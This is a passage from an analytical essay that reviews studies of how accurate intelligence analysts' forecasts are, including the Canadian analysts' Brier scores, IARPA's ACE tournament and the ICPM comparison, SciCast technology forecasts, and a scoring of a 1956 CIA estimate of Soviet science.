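In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) inferred probabilities for the forecasts in fourteen documents. Two were the declassified key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates, one on Iraq's stability and one on global terrorism. The others came from Stratfor and Jane's, companies that sell analysis based on open sources. The documents forecast 237 events, and the people who checked the outcomes could determine what happened for 187 of them. When two checkers both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time.

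The average absolute error over all fourteen documents was 0.356, modestly better than the 0.5 from always saying 50%. The NIE on terrorism did much better than the one on Iraq. Readers of the terrorism estimate inferred an average probability of 79% for the events that happened and 54% for those that didn't, for an error of 0.285. On Iraq the averages were 62% and 58%, so the estimate barely separated the two groups, and the error was 0.486. The average error for the 63 events in the two NIEs combined was about 0.37, close to the figure for all fourteen documents.

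Calibration was better. In an earlier analysis of ten of the documents, Lehner and colleagues found that 28 of the 34 events (82%) with an imputed probability of about 80% had occurred. Across all levels, the probabilities were off by around 10 percentage points, usually because the forecasts were slightly overconfident. Well-calibrated forecasts can still have a large absolute error, as Ada's did in the invented example.

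The calibration curves for the NIEs and the commercial products looked much alike. But Lehner and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from two NIEs, and the documents covered different events, so the similarity is only weak evidence that classified information added nothing.

### The Canadian record

The best evidence on a working intelligence unit comes from Mandel and Barnes's study of fifteen analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior government officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, these analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, then removed the numbers from the finished reports. With the numbers, readers of the drafts don't have to guess how likely the analyst thought an event was. For example, one analyst gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries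 would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

The drafts contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to 1,943 of those, leaving out forecasts that relied on words such as "could" or "might". Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes and could clearly determine whether the event had occurred for 1,562 forecasts. After a few further exclusions, 1,514 remained.

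The results were very good. Ninety-four per cent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, and the average Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, was 0.074. It splits into the parts described earlier:

0.016 (calibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (remainder) = 0.074

Someone who gave the overall frequency of events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. Dividing 0.182 by 0.240 gives the study's best-known result, that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, took this to mean that the unit "was right 76 percent of the time", which understates how often its forecasts were in the right direction. Mandel and Barnes compared the 76% with about 20% for the best political experts in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Those experts answered different questions,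 so the Canadian unit's higher figure could reflect easier questions as well as better forecasting.

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their forecasts were on average 7.6 points too close to 50%, and the gap was larger on hard or important subjects. Mandel and Barnes showed that a mechanical correction, which turned 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%, would have cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. But they fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and they advised other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

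The analysts still scored well when the excluded forecasts were counted. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous cases back in with partial outcomes, and to 0.097 when they instead treated the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50%. Smith's worry about easy questions is more serious, because the analysts mostly chose which forecasts to make, and a report on a stable country can include many safe ones. Mandel and Barnes pointed out that underconfidence was greater on the harder forecasts, the opposite of what they would expect if easy questions had caused it. Discrimination also remained high on the harder forecasts. But nobody outside the division forecast the same events, and the forecasts looked ahead about a year at most.

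Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts expressed in words, of which they could translate 2,013 into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this research, reanalysed the data, and found the same pattern whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves. However, accuracy fell substantially if readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves, so a minister could have taken a worse forecast from the finished report than the one in the analyst's draft.

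### Why 2,000 officials did so much worse

The largest study of national security officials suggests the opposite. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether there would be a ceasefire in Ukraine by the end of 2022.

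Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They also tended to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman gave some officials one version of a question and others its reverse, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%.

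The survey and the Canadian study measured very different things. Friedman's officials answered quickly from memory, and someone else chose the questions, which were often outside their specialities. He describes the results as measuring intuition rather than real-world judgements. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, had time to do research and consult colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to answer to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. The difficulty of the questions probably matters too, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

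No one has put the same questions to both groups, or randomly assigned some forecasts to review and others to none, so 0.280 should not be taken as the score for classified assessments, or 0.074 as proof that review cures overconfidence. In a randomized test of one remedy, Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not, almost entirely because they stated less extreme probabilities.

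### How many of these forecasts concerned technology?

As far as anyone can tell, very few of the scored forecasts were about technology. None of the fourteen documents that Lehner and colleagues scored was about technology. They dealt with Iran, Iraq, South Africa, Sudan and terrorism, and one forecast related to Iran's nuclear programme was about whether the Iranian government would back down. The description of Mandel and Barnes's public data set lists the analyst's experience and each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, but not its subject, so the number of technology forecasts among the 1,514 is unknown. Friedman's questions covered military, economic and political affairs.

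Nicholas Miller's study of 199 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) judgements on nuclear proliferation comes closest to scoring classified technology forecasts. According to Friedman's summary, the judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. They were only partly about technology, because whether a country gets the bomb depends on its leaders' decisions as well as its engineers' abilities.

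## Did open forecasters beat cleared analysts in the intelligence community's tournament?

The most widely repeated evidence on the value of secret information comes from research that US intelligence agencies paid for. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for these agencies, ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) to find better ways to collect, weight and combine many analysts' judgements. Five research teams recruited their own forecasters and competed on the same questions about world events. According to Mellers and colleagues, the tournaments covered more than 500 events and drew about a million forecasts.

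The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Its forecasters came from the general public and had no access to classified files. IARPA averaged each team's Brier scores over time as well as over questions, so a team that reached the right answer in the second week scored better than one that reached it in the tenth. *Forecasting tournaments* reports that the project's best formulas were on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

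Cleared analysts forecast separately from the five teams, on the ICPM, which IARPA and an office of the Director of National Intelligence had launched on the classified network in 2010. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over the market's lifetime, though a few hundred regulars did much of the trading. Some of the ACE questions also ran on the ICPM, so the public's forecasts could be compared with those of people who could read secret reports.

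### Where the 30% figure came from

David Ignatius wrote in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* (1 November 2013) that access to secret intercepts does not necessarily make analysts' forecasts more accurate. Citing an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project, he reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data.

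"30% better" presumably means a 30% lower error score, for example a Brier score of 0.14 instead of 0.20. It doesn't mean the public forecasters were right 30% more often.

Later accounts repeat the figure but use it to compare different groups. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes one in which the project as a whole beat the classified market by "25 or 30 percent". In the same account, superforecasters beat the project's own open market by about the same margin, but that comparison did not involve classified information. A 2017 paper by Mellers and other members of the project stated that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. It cited a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and three colleagues, which has circulated as an unpublished draft.

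The finished version of Goldstein's study cannot have been Ignatius's source, because its questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, calculated that less than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. They wondered whether he had seen results from the previous year, when superforecasters answered more than 100 questions, but they don't know. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, says that somebody leaked information about ACE to Ignatius and that the intelligence community never denied the claim. Nobody has published the data behind the original 30%.

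### What Goldstein and colleagues measured

Goldstein and colleagues compared the ICPM with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions. The project's most accurate method had an average daily Brier score of about 0.15, against 0.23 for the ICPM, a difference of 34.7% using the unrounded scores. The public forecasters appear to have won easily.

The winning method, a formula called All Surveys Logit, took the latest forecasts from selected members of the project's prediction poll and gave more weight to people with a better record, more expertise and a more promising psychological profile. It then "extremized" the combined probability by pushing it towards 0 or 100%. For example, squaring the odds would turn an average of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9), though the project estimated from data how hard to push. The project did this because each forecaster tends to hold only part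 of the available evidence and is suitably cautious. If they could pool all of it, they would usually be more confident than their average suggests.

This pool mixed a few dozen superforecasters with a much larger number of ordinary forecasters, so the study did not compare superforecasters alone with analysts. It also did not score analysts individually, since the ICPM's price is a combined forecast too.

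*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), gives the most detailed critique of the 30% claim. (Arb is a research consultancy, and "technicalities" is a forum username.) It points out that other comparisons in the same study were much less favorable to the public.

| Forecasts | Access to secrets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ICPM | yes | 0.23 |
| Good Judgment Project, best formula | no | 0.15 |
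| Good Judgment Project, prediction market | no | about the same as the ICPM |
| Good Judgment Project, simple average | no | notably worse than the ICPM |

Comparing the two markets is most informative because it comes closest to holding the method constant. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, wrote that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant. Ten per cent of 0.23 is about 0.02. If that is the gap between the two markets, then roughly 0.06 of the 0.08 gap between the ICPM and the best formula is the difference between the open market and that formula, which are two ways of combining open forecasts. Depending on the method, forecasters without classified access did notably worse than the ICPM, about as well, or a third better.

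Goldstein and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how all the candidates had performed. Picking the best of many methods this way tends to overstate how good it is, because the top score usually reflects some luck as well as skill. They replied that several of the project's other methods had scored within 2% of it. That is a good answer, because lucky selection among near-identical scores cannot explain much of a 34.7% gap.

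Arb found another possible distortion in the way ACE averaged scores over days. For example, a question might ask whether something will happen within two days, and a forecaster might think there is a 20% chance it happens on the first day, a 20% chance it happens on the second and a 60% chance it doesn't happen. The honest forecast on the first morning is 40%. But if the event happens that day, the question closes and the first day's forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up half. Multiplying each outcome's probability by that share gives 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 for "yes" and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "no". Because these are equal, the first-day forecast with the best expected score is 50%.

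The project's poll rewarded people according to this score, which gave them a reason to forecast slightly higher than they believed on such questions. ICPM traders earned points under a different rule that gave them no such reason. Judging both groups by the daily average may have given the poll a small advantage, though nobody seems to have estimated its size.

### Was it the formula or the people?

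Arb attributes the gap to the fact that polls that combine forecasts with good formulas currently beat prediction markets, especially small ones. The ICPM had to rely on an automated trader that always offered a price, because a classified network has too few people for buyers and sellers to find each other reliably. One enthusiastic trader can distort that price if each purchase moves it a lot, but a few well-informed traders may be unable to move it to where they think it should be if each purchase changes it only slightly. Ruhl considers prediction markets poorly suited to classified settings for this reason.

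Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accepted much of the criticism and admitted that imprecise wording on Good Judgment's website had added to the confusion. They wrote that the company has no data on whether any single superforecaster was more accurate than any single analyst. Superforecasters trading in a market could not be compared with the ICPM either, because the project did not give them a market until the following year. When it did, the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler called this the closest that existing data can come to a comparison of the superforecasters' market with the ICPM.

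This link is weak because it relies on a different year's questions and treats the lack of a significant difference as a tie. If it holds, superforecasters trading in a market would have done about as well as the best formula. That would count against Arb's emphasis on the formula and suggest that the ICPM was held back mainly by who its traders were, rather than by its use of a market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) supports this reading, as it found that the advantage of elite crowds over less select ones is substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls. All Surveys Logit gave extra weight to people with good records, so it also partly selected forecasters.

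The ICPM's traders also may not have been experts on what they were forecasting. Ruhl notes that intelligence analysts specialise while the ACE questions ranged widely, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Some traders may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. According to Tim Oliver, a commenter on Arb's review, Goldstein and colleagues suggested other explanations. One was that the project paid its forecasters $150 in gift cards for a year's work, while the ICPM used play money. Another was the tendency to overrate secret information.

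The study supports the claim that a well-run public poll can beat a play-money market of cleared staff with access to secrets, which is narrower than the claim that became famous. The two markets performed about equally, which also suggests that access to classified networks doesn't give a large advantage on questions like these. The secrets may still have been useful, since noise in a small, lightly traded market could have cancelled their benefit.

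### When both sides have clearances

The claim that the ICPM was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports rests on a different study, by Stastny and Lehner in 2018, which Samotin and colleagues cite. The ICPM forecasters and the analysts behind the reports all had access to classified information, so the study mainly tested their methods. Stastny and Lehner took 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each giving the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. They derived 99 forecasting questions from these reports and posted them on the ICPM.

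Turning the reports into questions usually meant making their wording much more precise. In the researchers' invented example, analysts warn that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year" and that two groups might clash. The resulting question is whether the two groups will fight before 1 January 2014, with at least 100 deaths within a week. Of the 99 questions, 71 were this precise and 28 kept the reports' vaguer language.

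Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports supplied the imputed probabilities. For each question, an analyst first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and stated the probability it implied. The analyst then adjusted that probability for events since publication and gave an updated personal forecast. Stastny and Lehner compared the imputed probabilities with the ICPM's prices on the day the analyst answered.

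| Forecast | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.302 |
| Reader's personal forecast before reading | 0.371 |
| Imputed from the report, adjusted for later events | 0.394 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.416 |

Stastny and Lehner concluded that fresher information could explain at most part of the market's advantage. The market's questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so traders could draw on later news. If that explained the gap, the gap should have been widest for the oldest reports, but it was narrower for them. The adjusted imputations also remained significantly worse than the market's forecasts. The market's many traders may, however, have known more together than the analysts who wrote any one report.

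Both methods badly overestimated how often events would happen. Readers thought the reports gave 24 events a chance of around 70%, but only eight occurred. The ICPM did no better in that range, where four of 15 events occurred. These results are much worse than those of the Canadian analysts, whose forecasts tended to be too cautious. Stastny and Lehner suspected that their own questions were unusually hard.

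### Did reading the reports help?

The readers made personal forecasts before and after reading the classified analysis. Their second forecast was more accurate than their first in 113 cases and less accurate in 91. If reading made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

That result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. It also doesn't compare people who know secrets with people who don't, because the readers already had clearances and belonged to the small group allowed to see these reports, so they may have known much of the material beforehand. No group gave a second forecast without reading anything, so the result doesn't show how much people improve simply by thinking again.

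The reports may have contained useful information even when their forecasts were poor. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from what they thought the report implied, and in 32 of those the change was an improvement. One reader started at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and then dropped to 25%. Readers seem to have sometimes used a report's account of the causes at work to reach a better conclusion than the report's. However, the researchers picked out this small group of cases after seeing the data, so the evidence is only suggestive.

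### Mandel's objection

David Mandel, who led the study of Canadian analysts, argued in 2019 that Stastny and Lehner had not measured the reports' accuracy. Readers recorded their own forecast of an event just before they estimated, on the same scale, the probability that the report implied. Mandel doubted that anyone could ignore their own forecast when making the second estimate, especially if the report was vague. In 22 of the 83 questions that had two or more readers, the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points.

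He reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' personal and imputed probabilities. Across the five readers, the average Brier scores of personal and imputed forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, meaning that readers who forecast well themselves also imputed more accurate forecasts to the reports. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 for the best to 0.362 for the worst, so the apparent accuracy of the reports depended heavily on who read them.

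Mandel also compared the readers' own forecasts with the market, which the original paper had not done. Their initial forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.252 for the forecasts they imputed to the reports, and were not significantly less accurate than the ICPM. After reading the reports, the readers were marginally more accurate than the market. Five analysts working alone had matched a crowd, so the wisdom of crowds is a doubtful explanation for the market's lead over the reports. Mandel suggested instead that extracting a number from a long document is difficult and adds noise.

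Even without the imputation problem, Mandel thought the comparison was uneven. ICPM traders chose their questions, updated their forecasts when they liked and learned how each one turned out. Analysts who write reports usually get their topics from managers and have to meet a policymaker's deadline, and they may never get a chance to revise.

Lehner and Stastny replied that a correlation between two forecasts of the same events is not evidence of bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the forecast from a weather website will produce two highly correlated sets of numbers, since both are higher in summer. To estimate the bias, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced that reader. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own forecasts. The difference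 between the squares of these figures (0.185 − 0.068) gives a rough estimate of the bias, about 12% of the variation in imputed probabilities.

They also rejected the idea that a report has a correct hidden probability. An author who writes "fair chance" may not have a number in mind, and a policymaker can act only on what the words convey. On this view, if readers' opinions affect how they interpret a report, that is one reason written reports forecast badly, not a flaw in the measurement.

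The reply deals well with the correlation of 0.52, but it doesn't explain why the readers did well. If five cleared analysts could match the ICPM without trading or averaging, the market's advantage over the reports probably had a lot to do with how the reports were worded. A minister is still worse off with such a report than with a number. But an agency might get much of the benefit by having its analysts state probabilities, without setting up a market.

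### Why the ICPM closed

The ICPM shut down because no agency would take responsibility for it. IARPA's job is to develop new techniques, not to run them permanently. The National Intelligence Council took over the programme for a while and then handed it back. Funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence products over its lifetime.

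To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the ICPM or ACE. They asked how new forecasting initiatives could become permanent, and grouped the answers by the obstacles they implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
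| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

Some of the incentives worked against the market. One interviewee thought that mid-level managers would fear a system that recorded when they had been wrong. Another pointed out that the market gave junior analysts' views the same weight as those of their superiors. A third doubted that important decisions often depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. An analyst who had ignored the ICPM remembered thinking of its traders as bored colleagues without "an actual job".

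The researchers found interviewees largely through their own contacts in forecasting, so the percentages may not represent the agencies as a whole. Hardly any interviewees gave bad forecasts as the reason the market closed, which suggests that the closure is weak evidence about its accuracy. Of the 18 with an opinion on where a future platform should run, nine wanted only an unclassified one, six wanted both kinds, and three wanted only a classified one. Supporters of open platforms valued the larger and more varied crowd, while the main worries were leaks and hostile governments manipulating the forecasts.

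### A fair trial

Mandel proposed a simple way to settle his dispute with Stastny and Lehner. An agency would post a set of questions on the ICPM and give the same questions to individual analysts or small teams working in the traditional way. Some analysts would answer with the seven official terms for likelihood, and others would give numbers. Researchers would convert the terms to numbers, either by taking the midpoint of each term's range or by asking analysts and readers what the terms meant to them. Researchers would not have to infer probabilities from long reports, and the trial would show how much accuracy is lost by using terms instead of numbers.

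Everyone in Mandel's trial would have a clearance, so it would compare methods but not show how much access to classified information helps. To measure both, the organisers would need to put every question to four groups, one for each combination of access and method.

| | Traditional drafting and review | Separate forecasts combined by a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
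| Open sources and classified files | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The difference between the rows is the value of the secrets, and the difference between the columns is the value of the method.

The participants should all be cleared analysts from outside the office that covers the subject, because people who work on it already know what the files contain. For each question, participants would be randomly assigned to forecast with or without the files, and everyone would do both over the course of the trial. This would keep differences in talent, motivation and experience from being mistaken for the effect of reading the files. Everyone would have to answer every assigned question by the same deadline, and the people who judge the outcomes would not see the forecasts.

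The hard part is finding enough questions. Suppose the organisers subtract one group's Brier score from another's on each question. The number of questions they need is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)²

where *d* is the true average difference and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences from one question to the next. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A value of 0.25 for *s* is plausible for forecasters who often disagree by 20 points or more. If one says 60% and the other 80%, their scores differ by 0.12 when the event happens and by 0.28 when it doesn't.

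| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | about 77 |
| 0.05 | about 200 |
| 0.03 | about 540 |
| 0.02 | about 1,200 |
| 0.01 | about 4,900 |

A difference of 0.03 would matter to a government, but detecting it would take about as many questions as ACE asked in four years. Under the same assumptions, Goldstein's 139 questions were enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more. If the open market's true advantage over the ICPM was 0.02, the study had roughly a one in six chance of finding it statistically significant. The study would have been just as likely to miss an advantage of that size for the cleared analysts.

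Using four groups helps somewhat, because each question provides two estimates of the value of secrets, one for each method. If those estimates were unrelated, about 270 questions would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.03. They would probably be related, since a surprising event tends to make everyone's forecasts worse, so the study would need between 270 and 540. Finding out whether secrets help one method more than the other is harder, because it means subtracting one uncertain difference from another. Detecting a gap of 0.03 between the two differences could take nearly 1,100 questions.

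Related questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because twenty forecasts about the same war can all fail for the same reason. A trial meant to settle whether open forecasters or cleared analysts predict technology better would need hundreds of technology questions across many programmes and countries, and those questions would have to resolve before the trial's funding ended.

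## How accurate are forecasts about science and technology?

IARPA funded SciCast, a public prediction market on science and technology run by George Mason University. The market had collected hundreds of questions by 2015, and 619 eventually resolved. There seems to be no published case of analysts with security clearances answering the same questions, so SciCast is evidence of how well open forecasters predict technology, but not of how much classified information would have helped.

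### Ten thousand people and a market

SciCast was part of IARPA's Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST) programme, which ran from June 2013 to June 2015. The programme aimed to combine the judgements of thousands of specialists into probabilities for about 1,000 events a year, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. SciCast's researchers had already run DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that took part in the ACE tournament. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAGGRE had about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month, and that the team planned for SciCast to have ten times as many of both. The launch notice, Overcoming Bias' *Announcing*, mentioned partnerships with two large scientific and engineering societies, but said the project wasn't allowed to pay its forecasters or give them prizes.

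*Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reported 130,000 forecasts from 10,000 participants over 540 days, an average of only 13 per person. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) reported about 200 forecasts a day on about 800 questions, an average of one forecast per question every four days.

According to George Mason University, the researchers hoped that tracking technology would help to identify advances in weapons, bioterrorism and cyberthreats. Many of the questions were much more ordinary. IARPA's examples include whether the next version of Microsoft's operating system would recognise hand gestures, when someone would demonstrate a graphene nano-antenna, and whether a communications project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would enter its third phase by June 2015. Privileged information would have helped with some of these. A security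 clearance might have helped with the DARPA question, because the agency's managers knew how their project was going, but it would probably have been useless for the Microsoft one, because the company's engineers held the relevant information.

The questions also show that technological events are hard to define. When the market opened in January 2014, it put the chance of Amazon using drones for "commercial package delivery" by the end of 2017 at slightly more than 50%, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014). In the researchers' own slides, the question was whether Amazon would deliver its first package by drone by then. In December 2016 Amazon flew a package to a customer near Cambridge, England, as part of a private trial. The answer to the slides' question is therefore yes, but the answer to the university's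 version is arguable. Another question was what the consumer version of Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, would cost on its general release, but Google never released one.

### How linked questions worked

SciCast's main technical novelty was letting forecasters make one question depend on another. Science 2.0's *SciCast Wants To Crowdsource Forecasting The Future* quotes an example from Charles Twardy, the project's leader, in which the success of a new solar cell depends on the price of a key material.

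Suppose the market forecast gives the material a 50% chance of becoming cheap. The cell's chance of success is 40% if the material becomes cheap and 10% if it doesn't, or 25% overall. An engineer who knows nothing about commodity prices, but thinks the cell would work well with cheap material, can raise the 40% to 60%. This raises the overall chance to 35% without changing the forecast for the material's price. If the material later becomes cheap, the forecast for the cell rises to 60% without anyone having to trade.

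An automated trader settles such bets with a logarithmic rule, which Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe in detail. For a change in a probability from *p* to *x*, the forecaster's points change by

*b* × ln(*x*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not,

where *b* is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is 100, the engineer gains 41 points if the material becomes cheap and the cell succeeds, and loses 41 if the material becomes cheap and the cell fails. If the material stays expensive, the bet is off. An engineer who really believes 60% expects to gain about 8 points once the material is cheap. Exaggerating to 80% would mean winning 69 points or losing 110, for an expected loss of about 2. The rule is therefore proper in the same sense as the Brier score.

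Linking questions creates a computing problem, because even 600 yes-or-no questions have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers. SciCast stored only the direct links between questions, in a Bayesian network, and calculated the rest from them. Users could add links, but had to place larger bets on those that took more computing power. The published accuracy figures don't show whether the links improved the forecasts.

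### What was SciCast 40% better than?

IARPA said independent testing found that SciCast exceeded "current accuracy benchmarks" by up to 40%. It did not name the benchmarks. The plan was to compare the forecasts with methods used in universities, industry and the intelligence community, so one benchmark may have come from an intelligence agency. "Up to" suggests that 40% was the best of several results.

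Twardy gave an average error of 0.3 for SciCast, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. That is a 40% reduction, but nothing confirms that IARPA's figure came from it. Twardy didn't define the error, which could be either absolute error or the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, because a coin toss scores 0.5 on both.

Either way, a coin toss is an easy benchmark to beat. Suppose a fifth of the events happen, roughly the rate for the yes-or-no questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed. Someone who forecasts 20% every time, without reading anything about the technology, would have an average absolute error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and would also score 0.32 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale. SciCast's 0.3 would be only slightly better than that. If half the events happened, 0.3 would be a much better result. Questions with more than two possible answers complicate the comparison further.

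Twardy reported an error of 0.1 when there were prizes, down from 0.3. From November 2014 to March 2015, the project offered $2,250 in shopping credit to each of its 15 most successful forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135. The money may well have made people try harder. The team had already found that small payments produced spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. But the drop in error is suspiciously large, and we cannot tell how much of it came from the prizes without knowing whether the prize questions were as hard as the others, or as far from being resolved when people answered them.

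IARPA also told potential users that markets are more accurate than averages of opinions, because people who forecast well gain more influence. Good evidence from politics supports this. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls on 261 geopolitical events, and the market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining poll forecasts was more accurate than its market, so the 40% may be weak evidence for markets if the benchmark was a simple average.

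SciCast lost its IARPA funding in 2015 and closed. The ICPM was still running and could have carried the same questions, so comparing the two might have shown how much security clearances help forecasters.

### Papers, patents and later platforms

A market can cover only the questions that someone thinks to ask, and the most important technologies may be ones that few people have noticed. ForeST generated many of its questions from signs in scientific papers and patents. IARPA says ForeST built directly on another programme, Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which developed software to search technical literature in several languages for emerging fields.

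Such software can identify a field where publications, citations or new technical terms are multiplying. To make a forecast that can be scored, someone has to turn that growth into a question, such as whether the number of patents in the field will double within three years. A field can also attract thousands of papers without producing a working device. The method depends on researchers being free to publish, and a secret weapons programme may leave no papers. A sudden stop in publication can be informative, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. There seems to be no published comparison of FUSE's results with classified assessments of the same fields.

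Jason Matheny, who managed ForeST, later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In 2020 the center launched Foretell, a public forecasting platform for questions about technology and security. Foretell later moved to a University of Maryland laboratory that works with the intelligence agencies, where it became INFER. The research organisation RAND then took it over. The center broke large questions, such as how competition between the United States and China would develop, into smaller measures that would be known within months or a few years. This makes scoring easier, but a correct forecast of next year's trade in computer chips is only indirect evidence about who will lead in ten years. Neither platform appears to have published an accuracy score for technology questions alone, or a comparison with people who had classified access.

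### Scoring a secret estimate of Soviet science

No tournament results are available, so the remaining option is to score an old classified assessment against what happened. One suitable assessment is the CIA's *Capabilities and Trends of Soviet Science and Technology* (1956), National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-6-56. The intelligence agencies agreed on it on 9 October 1956, almost a year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its last conclusion was that "fewer technological breakthroughs" were likely in the Soviet bloc than in the West, which had more first-rank scientists and more resources.

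Much of its evidence was open. The analysts used Soviet budget announcements and published research, and noted that literature from about 9,000 Soviet institutes, laboratories and university departments had reached the United States in 1955. They had no direct information on Soviet spending on product development, so they assumed that the ratio of development to research spending was the same as in the American military. Other passages may draw on secret reports, but a classified document can evidently rest largely on material that outsiders could also have read.

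The next estimate on the subject, CIA's *Soviet Science and Technology* (1959), gives a rough idea of how the forecasts had turned out by July 1959. In the table, "almost certainly" counts as 97% and "probable" as 67.5%, the midpoints of today's official ranges. Phrases such as "we believe" also count as 67.5%. The analysts of 1956 had no such scale, so these numbers are only an interpretation of their wording.

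| Forecast in 1956 | Probability | Situation by mid-1959 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of science graduates will grow rapidly | 67.5% | Yes: the Soviet total, four-fifths of the American one in 1956, was now larger | 0.11 |
| Political interference in research will diminish further | 67.5% | No: Communist Party control appeared to be tightening | 0.46 |
| Technology overall will remain below the US level | 67.5% | Yes | 0.11 |
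| Consumer technology will continue to lag far behind | 97% | Yes, as far as one can tell | 0.00 |
| There will be significant advances in guided missiles | 67.5% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Biology and agricultural science will improve | 97% | Unclear: still behind the West, but with more official support | – |
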